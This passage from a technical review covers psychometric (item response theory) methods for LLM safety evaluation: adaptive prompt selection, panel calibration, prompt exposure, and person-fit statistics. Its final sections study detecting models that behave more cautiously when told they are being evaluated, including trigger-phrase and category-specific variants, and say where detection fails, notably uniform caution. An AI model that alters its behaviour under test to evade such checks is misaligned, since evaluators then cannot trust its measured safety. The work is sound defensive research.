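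The researchers tested the five models from outside the panel in all four categories, for a total of 20 cases. Olmo-3-7B-Instruct and Granite-4.1-8B were within the panel's range in every category. The other three were outside it in seven cases, and the researchers completed the extension for six of these. The table compares ability estimates from the short adaptive test with those from the whole bank.

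| Model and category | Panel's range | Adaptive, before | Whole bank, before | Adaptive, after | Whole bank, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-H1R-7B, harmful requests | −0.76 to 1.05 | 4.91 | 3.60 | 3.12 | 3.28 |
| Phi-4, harmful requests | −0.76 to 1.05 | 2.76 | 2.19 | 2.80 | 2.26 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, harmful requests | −0.76 to 1.05 | 2.11 | 1.78 | 2.01 | 1.79 |
| Falcon-H1R-7B, over-refusal | −1.27 to 0.81 | −1.81 | −2.20 | −2.34 | −2.22 |
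| Falcon-H1R-7B, following constraints | −1.25 to 0.96 | 1.28 | 1.38 | 1.99 | 1.76 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, resisting false claims | −2.44 to 2.18 | 1.78 | 3.13 | 2.35 | 2.96 |

Before the extension, the two estimates for out-of-range models differed by an average of 0.71 logits on resisting users' false claims and 0.74 on harmful requests. The largest gaps were about 1.3 logits. Across the six completed cases, the extension reduced the average gap from 0.68 to 0.31. Some of that improvement was inevitable, because both later estimates use the same new prompts.

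The extension helped most with Falcon's result for harmful requests, where the gap fell from 1.31 logits to 0.16. For Phi-4, the gap barely changed, from 0.57 to 0.54. The reported standard errors for Phi-4's two later estimates are only 0.05 and 0.03, but they were calculated as if the prompts' difficulties were known exactly, so they leave out much of the real uncertainty.

The rule for starting an extension can also miss a model that needs one, because it depends on the adaptive estimate. In the last row, that estimate was 1.78, well inside the panel's range, while the whole-bank estimate was 3.13.

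### The limits of an older panel

A panel of older models may nearly always fail prompts made for a much safer model, so the results are almost the same for every prompt. The table shows this effect for nine panel models that each have an ability of 0 and respond 40 times.

| Difficulty of new prompt | Expected safe responses out of 360 | Standard error of difficulty | Chance of no safe responses |
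|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 180 | 0.11 | Almost 0 |
| 2 | 43 | 0.16 | Almost 0 |
| 4 | 6.5 | 0.40 | 0.1% |
| 6 | 0.9 | 1.06 | 41% |

Averaging over 50 prompts reduces this random error, but it doesn't remove errors by the judge. If the judge passes 2% of unsafe responses, a prompt with a true difficulty of 4 will appear to have a difficulty of about 3.2, and one with a true difficulty of 6 will appear to have a difficulty of about 3.8. No prompt can appear harder than about 3.9. Falcon's estimate of about 3.3 for harmful requests is close to that limit, although the judge in the study may have been more accurate.

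The search may also find prompts that are difficult only for the model under test. Wang and colleagues checked this by running the search on each panel model in turn. For harmful requests, it generally chose harder prompts for safer models, with a rank correlation of 0.90, or 0.82 when the difficulty estimates excluded the model's own responses to its new prompts. But the prompts it chose for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B were easy for the rest of the panel. They were chosen because that model responded safely to them about half the time, yet the fitted curves predicted that it would do so 83% of the time.

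The remedy is to update the panel as well as the prompts. Once an evaluator has placed a few safer models on the scale, it can add them to the panel and use them to calibrate the next set of prompts, which will be closer to those models' thresholds. Errors in placing the new models will carry over into the new calibration, so some original models should stay in the panel. If the evaluator has kept their weights, the original models can be retested years later unchanged, unlike human test takers.

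Evaluators can also use models to find new prompts to try. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (2025) trains one model to predict a question's difficulty from its content and another to write questions of a requested difficulty. It reports more reliable and efficient evaluation than common practice across 22 benchmarks and 183 language models. For a safety test, these predictions would be a reasonable starting point, but a panel would still need to check them.

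### Exposure and private prompts

In 1985, Sympson and Hetter proposed a way to stop adaptive tests for people from overusing their most informative items. After selecting an item, the program gives it to the test taker only with a certain probability, and otherwise moves on to another item. If the program selects an item in 80% of tests and the limit on its use is 20%, that probability is 0.25. Holding one item back makes the program select others more often, so testers run repeated simulations to find probabilities that keep every item within the limit.

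Limiting how often a question appears suits exams in which each person sees and might remember a few questions. It protects test prompts much less, because a company that receives a prompt through its API could keep an exact copy after one test. It would be safer to withhold some prompts from a given developer until a final evaluation.

Calibration can expose a whole prompt bank at once. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected model responses through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. Their prompts were already public, but a private bank calibrated this way would pass through many companies' servers. Evaluators can avoid this by running both a panel of open models and the judge on their own computers.

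If the prompts are private, other researchers can't look for wrong labels, repeat the test or confirm that its subjects are balanced. If the prompts are also rotated, models tested at different times get different ones, which rules out a paired comparison and adds error from linking the prompt sets to a common scale. This link error hardly matters for short tests, but it matters more for long ones. With a discrimination of 1, a link error of 0.1 logits raises the standard error of the difference between two models from 0.45 to 0.46 with 40 threshold prompts per model, and from 0.09 to 0.13 with 1,000.

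An evaluator can recover some of this openness by publishing each pool after retiring it, along with its item parameters and every model's responses. Publishing a cryptographic hash of the pool beforehand would let readers confirm that nobody had altered it since.

Some benchmarks are easy enough to rebuild completely. Zhang and colleagues built a second version of Jailbreak Distillation with none of the original prompts. The two versions ranked ten models similarly, with a Kendall correlation of 0.822, so 41 of the 45 pairs of models were in the same order. That is enough for a rough ranking, but unless the versions are linked, a change in a model's success rate between them could come from the prompts.

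### Detecting altered behaviour under test

A calibrated bank can also show when a model's responses don't fit its estimated ability. For example, suppose that ability implies probabilities of 95%, 80%, 20% and 5% of responding safely to four prompts. The probability of passing the two easy prompts and failing the two hard ones is then 58%. Failing the easy ones and passing the hard ones gives the same score but has a probability of only 0.01%.

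Psychometricians measure this with person-fit statistics. A common one starts with the logarithm of the probability of the whole response pattern:

l = Σ [x ln P + (1 − x) ln(1 − P)],

where x is 1 for a safe response and 0 for an unsafe one. Subtracting the expected value of l and dividing by its standard deviation gives a statistic called l_z, which is strongly negative for improbable patterns. In exams for people, a very low value can be a sign of cheating or carelessness. For an AI model, leaked prompts could have the same effect if the model passes hard ones it has seen and fails easier ones it hasn't.

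Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used 196 HarmBench items to test whether l_z could detect models that behave unusually cautiously during an evaluation. They used system prompts to tell models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. The instruction to be cautious applied to every request in some runs, and in others only to the model's weakest category of harm or to requests containing a trigger phrase. They flagged any run with an l_z below a cut-off that 10% of 171 ordinary models also fell below.

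| When the model was extra cautious | Plain instruction | Persona | Incentive | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest category only | 10 of 11 | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 90% |
| Trigger phrase only | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 97% |
| Every request | 2 of 11 | 2 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 35% |

The method works well when a model is more cautious on only some prompts, because its responses to those prompts are safer than expected from its other responses. A model that is more cautious about everything looks like an ordinary model with higher ability, so its response pattern usually seems normal.

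Comparing the model's ability with an earlier estimate fills this gap. When the model was more cautious on every request, its ability rose by a median of 1.69 logits, and a 40-item test flagged 84% of those runs. The two methods together detected 94% to 97% of runs in each of the three groups. The 10% false-alarm rate is for the first method alone, and adding the second can only raise it.

With 10 or 11 runs in each cell, these rates are imprecise. Even ten detections out of ten are consistent with a true rate as low as 69%. False alarms would also be common if few models altered their behaviour. If 50 models in 1,000 did so selectively, the person-fit test would flag about 47 of them along with 95 ordinary models, so only about a third of the flags would be correct. A flag is therefore a reason to investigate a model, but it doesn't prove that the model behaves differently under test.

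The models in this study were following instructions. A model trained to hide its usual behaviour might vary its responses more carefully, and the researchers say their results do not show whether these methods would detect it. The comparison with past ability would also fail if the model had been equally cautious in the earlier test.

Person-fit tests need prompts of varying difficulty, which conflicts with choosing every prompt at the threshold. If a model has a 50% chance of responding safely to every prompt, all response patterns are equally probable, so the test can't flag any of them as suspicious. An evaluator using this check should keep some easy and hard prompts in the set.

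Saved responses can also show whether a model behind an API has changed. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that, over two months, an API model's results changed on 33.6% of TruthfulQA items under the same model name, compared with about 2% expected from ordinary variation. An evaluator who used that model to link old and new prompts could have mistaken the change in the model for a change in prompt difficulty.
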